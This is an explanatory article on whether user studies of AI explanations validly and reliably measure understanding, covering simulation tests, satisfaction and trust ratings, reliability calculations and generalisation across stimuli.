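# Are human-subject evaluations of AI explanations valid and replicable measurements?

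## What do user studies of AI explanations try to measure?

Explainable AI is a research field that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Its researchers develop explanation methods, which produce information about why a model gave an output, such as highlighted words, weights on input features, similar examples or written reasons. Researchers can test whether a method works with a user study, an experiment in which they show people explanations and record their answers, ratings or decisions. They may then call the model or the explanation "interpretable" based on those results. How well supported that claim is depends on what the results measure, and psychologists and educational testers have had standards for judging this since at least the 1950s.

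### A film-review study

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews positive or negative. It labels the review "Slow to start, but the cast is superb and the ending moved me to tears" as positive, and an explanation method highlights the five words that most influenced the label (slow, superb, ending, moved and tears). One group of participants studies a dozen reviews presented this way and then answers questions. A second group, the AI-only condition, sees the same reviews and labels without highlights. A third group may get a placebo explanation, such as five words highlighted at random, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model.

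The researchers can record at least five outcomes, and a participant can score high on any of them without understanding the classifier.

| Outcome | What the participant does | How a high score could arise without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy | Predicts the classifier's label for a new review (forward simulation), or for a review already seen after an edit, such as "superb" changed to "dull" (counterfactual simulation) | The participant judges the review and assumes that the classifier agrees |
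| Trust rating | Rates a statement such as "I trust this classifier" | The participant trusts computers in general |
| Satisfaction rating | Rates whether the explanation is satisfying, complete or detailed enough | The highlights look plausible, wherever they came from |
| Reliance | Gives a verdict, sees the classifier's label, then keeps the verdict or switches | The participant defers to save effort |
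| Decision accuracy | Decides, with the classifier's help, whether the reviewer liked the film; the researchers check against the reviewer's star rating | The classifier is usually right and the participant copies it |

Published studies measure much the same outcomes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and sorted what they measured into trust, understanding, usability (which includes satisfaction) and the joint performance of person and AI. They separate the trust people report in a questionnaire (a trust rating) from the trust they show by how often they agree with the model (reliance). They also separate how well people believe they understand from the understanding they can demonstrate on a task, and note that the two often differ.

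Studies don't always use these terms to mean the same thing. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) defines reliance as whether the user is "willing to provide control to the machine", which is an attitude. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), one measure of reliance is how often people adopt the AI's advice after first disagreeing with it, which is behaviour. "Understanding" is also ambiguous. The healthcare review rightly separates understanding the explanation from understanding the model's behaviour, since a participant may see that the shaded words counted for most and still have no idea what the classifier will do with the next review. Two studies that both report a gain in "understanding" may therefore have measured different things. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user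 studies, also found inconsistencies in how researchers measure the attributes of explanations.

### Interpretability as an unobserved property

In testing, a construct is the "concept or characteristic the test is designed to measure", according to the *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, a US association of measurement specialists. Some constructs cannot be observed directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status. A researcher can record a person's income and infer status from it, but the inference rests on an assumption about how the two are linked, and the assumption fails for an artist with a large fortune and a small income. Inferring understanding from simulation accuracy relies on roughly the same kind of assumption.

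*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) applies this view to AI models by treating interpretability as a latent property, one that nobody can set or measure directly. Designers can change factors that may influence it, such as the number of input features, the visibility of the model's workings or the screen layout, and researchers can record outcomes such as how well people predict the model's output or how closely they follow it.

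Their experiments show why the distinction matters. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Only the number of features the model used (two or eight) and whether its coefficients were visible varied. Judged by simulation accuracy alone, the visible two-feature model would have been a success, because people predicted its output best, as expected. But they did not follow it more closely, and in the first experiment people who could see a model's coefficients were *less* likely to correct its large mistakes on unusual apartments.

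*Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (2022) distinguishes measures that reflect a latent property, such as interpretability, from measures that form it. If someone replaces a decision tree with a neural network, people presumably take longer to predict the output, so prediction time reflects interpretability. Tree depth helps form interpretability, because changing the depth changes how interpretable the tree is. In the film-review study, the number of highlighted words is a suspected cause of interpretability and simulation accuracy is a suspected effect. A researcher can count the words to find out how short an explanation is, but needs human subjects to find out whether short explanations help.

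Satisfaction ratings are on the side of the effects, but they are an awkward case. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. Feeling and fact can come apart. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security payments. A third of them got useful explanations, a third got placebo explanations and a third got none, and all then took a test without help. People rated the useful and the placebo explanations as equally satisfying. On the test, the group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group. (Its errors were not significantly smaller than those of the group without explanations, although it did earn significantly higher accuracy bonuses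 than both.)

Performance tests can also be a poor measure of understanding. Hoffman and colleagues cite research on a simulated industrial process in which operators controlled the process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. In another study they cite, people who drew a better diagram of a system did not predict its behavior better. Hoffman and colleagues sensibly recommend using more than one method to probe what a user understands, but this leaves open what a researcher should conclude when the methods disagree.

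### Three levels of evaluation

Much of the vocabulary for these studies comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and complained that researchers judged it by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation instead, which differ in who takes part and what they do.

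In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task with the system's help. For instance, doctors diagnose patients, and the researchers assess the quality of the diagnoses. For the film-review classifier, the editors of a review site could use it for a month to sort incoming reviews. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

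In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified version of the task. The participants are laypeople instead of specialists, so the study costs less and can recruit more of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples. The first, which they describe as a basic test of face validity (whether an explanation looks right), is to pick the better of two explanations. The second is to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation). The third is to state what would have to change in an input to give a different output (counterfactual simulation).

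Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher uses a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of highlighted words, as a proxy for interpretability and shows that a new method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model. They also allow it when a method is immature or when human experiments would be unethical.

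Each step away from the real task makes an evaluation cheaper but adds an assumption. A simulation test with crowdworkers is evidence about the editors' work only if it keeps whatever makes that work hard. A word count is evidence about how people would do on the simulation test only if shorter explanations are easier to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed these links between types of evaluation as open problems and said that, in the meantime, a paper's claim should match the type of its evaluation.

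### What makes a score a good measurement?

The first requirement is consistency. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. If the simulation test contains only four reviews, a participant who guesses every label has a one-in-sixteen chance of a perfect score and might get only one label right the next day. Ranking participants by such a test partly ranks them by luck. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of a statistical model of teacher effectiveness that gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although nobody's teaching changes that much in a year.

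A consistent score may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on job tests that permit AI assistants, stress that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score and is not a permanent property of a test. If participants in the film-review study predict 90% of the labels, that is good evidence that they can predict the classifier on similar reviews, but poor evidence that the highlights taught them anything. Anyone who reads English knows that "superb" is praise, so scores in the AI-only condition might be just as high.

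Test designers call this problem construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that scores depend on something other than the construct, in this case ordinary reading. The test may also leave out part of the construct, which is called construct under-representation. For example, if every review in the test is clearly positive or negative, the score doesn't measure whether participants understand how the classifier handles sarcasm, where they would most need to know how it behaves.

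Reliability does not guarantee validity. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports a questionnaire about explanations in which each scale was internally consistent, meaning that answers to related questions agreed. But scores on differently named scales were so strongly correlated that the statistics could not show that the scales measured different constructs.

Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that a score relates to its construct in the same way in every group. For example, software engineers and film students might both rate the statement "I understand how this classifier works". An engineer might take it to be about the training data and the mathematics and answer 2 out of 7, while a student might take it to be about which words matter and answer 5. The two could still be equally good at predicting the classifier's output.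 *Measurement invariance of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire*, a study of a mental health questionnaire for children, explains that a difference between group averages reflects a real difference only if people at the same underlying level give equivalent answers regardless of their group.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers often express the size as a standardised mean difference (SMD), the gap between two group averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within the groups. If highlights raise simulation accuracy by half a standard deviation, a study with 20 people per group has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect with the usual significance test. With about 64 per group, the chance rises to 80%. A small study that finds no effect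 therefore does not show that the highlights are useless.

Replication means running a study again to see whether it gives the same result. In a direct replication, researchers keep the same reviews, highlights and questions but recruit new participants. Swapping the film reviews for restaurant reviews would test whether the effect carries over to new material. The second apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues was closer to this second kind. They scaled the New York prices down to typical US levels and got results quite close to their earlier findings.

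They also preregistered their experiments. Preregistration is a time-stamped public record of the hypotheses, sample size and analysis, made before anyone sees the data. The film-review study had five outcomes, so one may well come out favourably by chance. The record lets readers check whether the researchers had planned to rely on that outcome.

### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

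It seems that few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people, although the best-known figure, fewer than 1%, is probably too low. It comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, for which Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research publications. A search of titles and abstracts for terms such as "explainable AI" returned 18,254 papers. Adding terms such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" cut these to 253, which the team describes as papers with claims about human explainability. Three people scored each of these papers, setting 16 aside as off topic and finding a test on people in 128 and none in 109. The 128 papers are 54% of those on topic and 0.7% of everything the first search returned. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that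 they had expected 30 or 40%.

Suh and colleagues' 0.7% counts all 18,001 papers outside the final set as untested, though nobody scored those papers. The second search also looked for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", so it could easily miss an abstract that mentions "a user study with 200 participants". Rong and colleagues searched for "user study" and "participant", along with broader terms for explanation, and found 97 papers in five years of just nine publication venues. The whole literature therefore very likely held more than 128 in a decade. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which both teams cite, covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated with users. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. By any of these estimates, most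 papers on explanation methods report no test on people.

The tests that did take place were often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Many recruited college students when the intended users were doctors, pilots or security specialists, and some relied on two or three experts. According to Suh and colleagues, many of the evaluations amounted to asking "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others asked which of two explanations was more explainable when one was clearly worse, with grammatical errors or flawed logic. Suh and colleagues do not say how many papers did this.

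In the film-review study, each participant would answer the yes-or-no question with one opinion about a word they had to define for themselves. The comparison would be between the highlights and an explanation nobody would choose, and the highlights could do better without helping anyone predict a label.

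## How does a simulation test work, and what does its score show?

Simulation accuracy looks like the film-review study's best evidence that a participant understands the classifier, because a prediction is right or wrong however pleasing the highlights look. Researchers call the degree to which people can predict a model's behaviour its simulatability, and they estimate it with a simulation test. Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two such tests on students for *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Much of the later work followed their design, and researchers still use it, although the models explained in those tests are now small and dated.

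### Two tests, step by step

The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's prediction but no explanation.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new inputs again, with no explanations in view.

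The result is the accuracy in the fourth phase minus the accuracy in the second.

The counterfactual test had only two rounds. In the first, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an edited version, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second, they did the same items again with an explanation of the model's prediction for the original input.

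One of the originals was the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model labelled positive. A program swapped some of its words for similar ones to produce "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the task was to predict whether the label would change. One explanation method gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights. The program had kept both words and replaced "sucks", the only notable negative word, with a similar one. This suggested that the label would stay positive, and it did. Three of six answers were right without explanations and five of six with them.

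As the example shows, the edited reviews barely read as English. Hase and Bansal concede that no real reviewer would write them, but note that the model still produces an output for such inputs, and they want to assess all of its behaviour.

### Four controls

Hase and Bansal made four design choices that no earlier study had combined. Each choice removes one way an explanation method could look better than it is.

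The study kept the test items separate from the explained items because some explanations contain the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation for a review can read off the label. Three earlier studies had people predict outputs for the same items that came with explanations.

The researchers also measured accuracy in a second phase, before anyone saw an explanation. People who study 16 reviews with the model's labels will learn something about the model from the labels alone, for instance that it misses sarcasm. Without this baseline, the researchers would credit the explanations with that learning.

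The third control keeps participants from scoring well just by judging the film reviews correctly themselves. The model was right about 81% of the time, so a participant who judged every review correctly and knew nothing about the model would have predicted 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal chose items so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, which cuts this participant's score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, the edit changed the model's prediction half the time, so repeating the original prediction also scores 50%. With this control, the test contains far more of the model's mistakes than a user would normally meet, so the score does not estimate how often people would predict the model correctly in everyday use.

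Finally, participants had to answer every item. An explanation might be the rule "reviews containing 'superb' are positive", which may almost always hold but applies to few reviews. If participants could skip the others, they would score close to 100%, and the method would look excellent even though it doesn't help with most reviews.

### What Hase and Bansal found

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded three people and tested ten a second time with a new dataset and method, which gave them 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One dataset contained excerpts from film reviews, and the other was a table of personal records from which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

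The study compared five explanation methods. LIME approximates the model around one input with a weighted sum of features and shows the features with the largest weights. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction will very probably stay the same. The prototype method is itself a model that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that would change the prediction. The composite method combines all four.

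| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations (%) | 62.67 | 70.74 | 69.71 | 63.13 |
| LIME (change in points) | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

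The first two results columns and the last two group the same answers differently. LIME's gain of 11.25 points therefore covers both kinds of test on the income records, and the prototype method's gain of 9.53 points covers both datasets. Only these two of the 20 changes, shown in bold, are statistically significant. If no method had any effect, about one in 20 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The intervals around all the estimates are wide, so the table is weak evidence that the other methods are useless.

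One test item shows why explanations failed. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after participants saw explanations. Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet", which the edit had removed, so the rule no longer applied. LIME listed the three words that changed, but their weights were so small that they gave little reason to expect the changes to matter. In the forward test, some participants also found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples.

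### Editing a text to change the prediction

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, thought simulation might be too hard for people who had seen only a few examples, so they gave 173 crowdworkers a second task. Participants first guessed whether a model had classified a hotel review as genuine or fake. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident in its prediction or, ideally, change it. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not alter the experience the reviewer described. The model's prediction and confidence updated as they typed.

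Some groups also saw explanations during training, which updated too, but no group saw them during the test. One test review followed every two training reviews, so participants had less to remember than in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

Arora and colleagues chose fake reviews because people are bad at spotting them, with an accuracy of around 60% against almost 90% for the models. Participants would therefore have few opinions of their own to confuse with the model's. These are the results for a classifier based on the language model BERT:

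| Explanation in training | Model outputs guessed correctly | Test reviews whose prediction participants changed | Average fall in model confidence in the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients (another way to score each word's contribution) | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Word weights from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
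| The same weights plus a list of 40 influential words | 55.7% | **31.6%** | **23.6** |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses, which were barely better than chance. Someone who ignored the model and judged the reviews with 60% accuracy would agree with BERT on about 58% of them, if their mistakes were unrelated to BERT's. The group without explanations scored 57.1%, so its participants may have been judging the reviews themselves and ignoring the model.

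The editing task did show a difference between the methods. The list of influential words raised the share of changed predictions by an estimated 18.7 points (interval 10.8 to 26.6). A second model adds up a weight for each word, and participants who had seen those weights reduced its confidence by about 3 points more than those who had not. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but the interval from their regression (−0.2 to 6.0) includes zero.

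I read the editing result as evidence of a narrower ability than understanding the model. Participants who had seen the list could remember some of its words and insert or delete them, and about a fifth of their edits involved these words. Knowing the words is useful knowledge about BERT that the guessing task did not detect, but a person can know them without knowing how the model weighs them against the rest of the review.

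### Guessing what activates a neuron

In these tests people predict a model's final output, but researchers can also ask them to predict the activity of a single unit inside it. Image models consist of many such units, loosely called neurons, and each responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tests these predictions with a forced choice. Participants see reference images that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly, then pick which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Someone who guesses would be correct 50% of the time on average.

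The team tested feature visualisation, in which a program generates synthetic images that activate the unit as much as possible. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with these images as references and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the team had meant as a simple baseline. Without references, they were close to chance. People with experience of such networks did no better than laypeople.

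Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the test on nine image models for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* and collected more than 130,000 responses. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all nine models, and neither larger models nor larger training sets raised it.

However, the 80% accuracy depends heavily on the test being easy. The two photographs in each question came from the images that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the models, the team repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Participants had learned to recognise the images that activate the unit most, which reflect only a small part of what it does.

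Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a second problem through a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the model ViT-B/32. Participants could still see the weakly activating references, so they could work out what the unit did *not* respond to and eliminate one of the photographs.

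In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its own, which reverses their order. Subtracting a baseline is a crude correction, and the original gap was small. Still, a three-point difference between models means little when their scores from elimination alone differ by six.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tests that had no wrong answer to eliminate. Participants either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active or described the feature in words. The features were patterns across many neurons, extracted by a second network. The analysis covered 377 people and six models. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, a conventionally trained model scored 86, while four newer general-purpose models of the same size scored between 71 and 80. The models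 ranked similarly on the description test, which is some evidence that the two tests measure a common property.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a much smaller study, in which 21 people named what two features responded to and then rated how active each would be in different parts of new images. The researchers discarded the answers of people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. This may remove careless participants, but it also removes those who tried and failed to understand the features, whose failures are part of what the test should measure.

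### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

A simulation test measures whether a language model's verbal explanation of one answer helps someone predict its next answer. The explanation may or may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer, and the test does not measure this. If a model answers that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim", a reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it then answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the first answer was correct.

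*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports the most recent test of this kind with people. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could well be chance. But the volunteers became much surer of their predictions, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

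In Hong and Roth's study, prediction accuracy depended far more on how they built the follow-up questions than on the explanations. One of their seven methods changed a quantity, turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?", and people correctly predicted 82% of those answers before they saw any explanation. Another method reversed an assumption in the question, and people correctly predicted only 36%. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +6 points, depending on the method. A researcher who used only one method could therefore report that explanations help, make no difference or slightly reduce accuracy.

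The participants' written reasons show how explanations can make predictions worse. Some people first predicted GPT-4's next answer correctly, then switched to a wrong prediction because they relied on a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

When a model writes free text, nobody can predict its exact words. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split each explanation into points, such as "the summary should include the key event". They kept only the new inputs to which all the points applied, and had people check how many of the points appeared in the model's output for those inputs. The share was 81% to 89% for news summaries, depending on how the model had produced its explanation, and 51% to 59% for medical suggestions.

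These figures measure how well the model's behaviour matched its explanations. They are weaker evidence about readers, because participants checked outputs instead of predicting them. The study also didn't compare them with readers who had seen no explanation, and most readers would expect a news summary to include the key event anyway. Leaving out inputs to which an explanation doesn't apply also brings back the problem that Hase and Bansal solved with forced answers. Limpijankit and colleagues deal with it by reporting a second score for how varied the remaining inputs are.

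Many newer studies have language models make the predictions because studies with people are hard to scale up (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026).

### What else can raise the score?

Later researchers have not always used the controls that Hase and Bansal published in 2020. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier that highlights the passages behind its decision. On beer reviews, participants correctly predicted 80.8% of its outputs without explanations and 98.3% with them. On news articles, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 86.7%.

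The first baseline is probably high because the classifier was right on 88.5% of beer reviews, so people could often predict its output from their own judgement of a review.

The gains have a different problem, which is that participants saw the explanation of the same output they had to predict. This follows Doshi-Velez and Kim's original description of forward simulation, but it means an explanation can succeed by revealing the answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that their explanations improve people's understanding of the model, but they measured whether people can work out an output from its explanation. Those people might do no better on a new review without highlights.

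*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a clear example of the risk. It presents a chatbot that answers questions about text classifiers. Six people, four of whom co-wrote the paper, used the chatbot's explanations of a text to guess the classifier's label for that text. They were right 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, but nobody attempted the task without explanations.

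Written justifications scored highest, at 94.7%. A separate language model wrote them, not the classifier. In the basic version, the researchers gave this model the classifier's label and asked it to explain it. One sample justification for a hate-speech classifier mentions repeated insults about someone's body, which leaves little doubt that the label was "offensive". A justification like this can produce a near-perfect score without containing any information about how the classifier works.

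Practice is a confound that Hase and Bansal did not fully remove. They attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations alone. But participants in the second round were answering the same questions again, and in the forward test they had also studied the same examples twice. To separate the two influences, researchers need a second group that repeats everything without explanations:

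effect of explanations = (second score − first score, with explanations) − (second score − first score, without explanations)

Hase and Bansal in effect assume that the last bracket is zero. Their results suggest it was small, if not zero, because every method involved the same repetition and most scores hardly moved. They also checked whether low scorers had drifted back towards the average, and found that this did not explain their main results. Practice would tend to inflate gains, so it casts more doubt on LIME's 11.25-point gain than on the many results near zero. It could also have inflated Hong and Roth's two-point gain. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by putting people with and without explanations in separate groups.

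### Does predicting a model mean understanding it?

Hase and Bansal write that simulatability "indicates that a person understands why a model produces the outputs it does". The best argument for this view comes from Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They argue that understanding a cause means knowing how changing it would change the effect. Someone who can predict how a unit's activation will change when a researcher covers the dog's head in a photograph knows whether the unit depends on the head. On this view, a person who could predict the results of enough different changes would understand everything about the model, or at least everything that matters for using it.

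Their own experiment shows how hard it is to build the kind of test they argue for. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and chose the copy that would activate a unit more strongly. They were right 67% of the time with synthetic reference images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of references, and 60% with no references. Choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible was right about 63% of the time, so most of the participants' advantage over chance could have come from sensible guesses about photographs in general.

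People can also predict well by following a rule that has nothing to do with the model's reasons. When a follow-up question was almost a paraphrase of the first, many of Hong and Roth's participants assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer, and they were usually right. Similarly, the industrial operators that Hoffman and colleagues mention did well despite a poor understanding.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that a person doesn't understand the model or that the calculation is too long to do in their head. In Arora and colleagues' study, one group saw the word weights of the model that just adds them up. Those weights explain almost everything about how such a simple model works, yet the group correctly guessed 54.5% of its outputs, compared with 53.1% for the group without explanations. A hotel review contains dozens of words, and few people can remember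 a weight for each and add them up. Arora and colleagues argue that someone may know several of a model's associations without being able to work out how they combine.

A high score is better evidence of understanding when shortcuts lead to wrong answers. The test therefore needs reviews that the classifier gets wrong, edits that change its prediction and inputs that are not extreme examples. Hase and Bansal's balancing covers the first two. Hong and Roth asked participants how they had reached each prediction, which adds little work. A participant who applied a criterion from GPT-4's explanation may get the same score as one who just repeated GPT-4's previous answer, but researchers can tell them apart by their written reasons.

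## Would the same people and the same explanations give the same scores again?

A participant in the film-review study who predicts 12 of 16 labels correctly might predict only 9 of the next 16 without understanding the classifier any less. Test theory treats a score as the sum of two parts: a true score, which is the average the person would get over endless repetitions of the test, and an error that changes from one repetition to the next. Reliability compares how much the two parts vary across people:

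reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

At a reliability of 1, every difference between participants' scores is real. At 0, every difference is luck.

### How reliable is a 16-item test?

Suppose participants predict 70% of labels correctly on average, their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each person answers 16 yes-or-no items of equal difficulty. These assumptions are illustrative, although Hase and Bansal's participants had similar average accuracies before they saw explanations.

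The variance in true accuracy across people is 0.10² = 0.01. For a person with true accuracy p, the error variance is p(1 − p) ÷ 16. The average of p(1 − p) across people is 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.20, so the average error variance is 0.20 ÷ 16 = 0.0125. The reliability is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0125), or about 0.44, which means more than half of the variation in scores is due to chance.

With 64 items, the error variance falls to about 0.003 and the reliability rises to about 0.76. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result directly. If a test becomes k times as long and the added items are like the old ones, then:

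new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

With four times as many items, the reliability would be 4 × 0.444 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.444) = 0.76. A reliability of 0.90 would require about 180 items. Hase and Bansal gave each participant 16 or 32 items per test.

Reliability depends heavily on how much people's true accuracy varies. If its standard deviation were 0.05, the reliability of the 16-item test would be only 0.16, and if it were 0.15, the reliability would be 0.66. Researchers therefore have to estimate reliability for the people and items in their own study, because there is no general figure for "a simulation test" that they can look up.

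Low reliability also hides relationships between scores, which psychologists call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose that understanding and satisfaction really correlate at 0.50, and that the simulation test has a reliability of 0.44 and the satisfaction questionnaire 0.90. The researcher should then expect to observe a correlation of about 0.32, and might conclude that satisfied users understand the model only slightly better than dissatisfied ones. With the 64-item test, the expected correlation would be 0.41. Attenuation shrinks a correlation towards zero but does not change its sign, so it cannot explain a clearly negative correlation.

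### A dependable effect with undependable scores

A test that ranks individuals badly can still compare groups well, because errors largely cancel out in an average. For example, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, had students do well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and slow down when the word is the name of another colour. A large replication project found this slowdown in every attempt. Yet the size of each person's slowdown had a reliability of only 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another, despite 240 trials per person in each condition.

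In another task, people respond faster to a large letter than to the small letters that make it up. That effect was also robust and about the same size in both sessions, but its estimated reliability was zero.

The explanation is the variance between people. Experimenters want little of it because it adds noise when they compare averages, but ranking people requires it. If highlights raised every participant's accuracy by exactly ten points, the effect would be easy to detect, but the gains couldn't be used to rank participants.

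Gains can also be less reliable than the scores they come from, because subtracting the first score from the second removes much of the stable difference between people but keeps the measurement error in both. In a task where people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows, Hedge and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66 for response times in the easy and hard conditions, but 0.40 for the difference between them.

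Hase and Bansal's main result is also a gain of this kind. If true gains vary across people with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the errors in the two 16-item rounds are independent, the reliability of the gains would be 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.025), or about 0.09. With enough participants, such scores could still show that highlights help on average, but not which people they help. A claim that explanations work better for, say, people who enjoy hard thinking therefore needs a much longer test.

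### Would different film reviews give the same result?

The film reviews in a user study are a sample, just as the participants are, and another dozen reviews might give a different result. The psychologist Herbert H. Clark made this argument about language experiments in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Words and sentences differ from one another, as participants do, but researchers were analysing them as "fixed", as if the ones they tested were the only ones of interest. Such an analysis does not support conclusions about stimuli outside the sample, as Chang and Lane explain in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*.

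To see how much this matters, suppose that one group sees highlights, another doesn't, and both predict labels for the same reviews. With N people per group and R reviews, the difference between the groups' average accuracies would vary from one study to the next by:

variance = 2 × (variance between people) ÷ N + (variance of the highlights' effect across reviews) ÷ R + 2 × (leftover variance) ÷ (N × R)

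The first and last variances can be 0.01 and 0.20, as in the earlier example. For the middle one, assume that highlights help with some reviews and mislead on others, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error, which is the square root of the total, is then:

| People per group | Reviews | Standard error (points) | Standard error if the analysis treats reviews as fixed |
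|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 12 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 120 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Using ten times as many reviews halves the error, but recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces it. The design in the middle row, with 500 people per group and 12 reviews, is the riskiest. If highlights make no difference on average across all reviews, a researcher who uses this design and treats the reviews as fixed would still find a statistically significant effect about 65% of the time instead of 5%. The effect would be real for those 12 reviews, so a direct replication that reused them would probably find it again.

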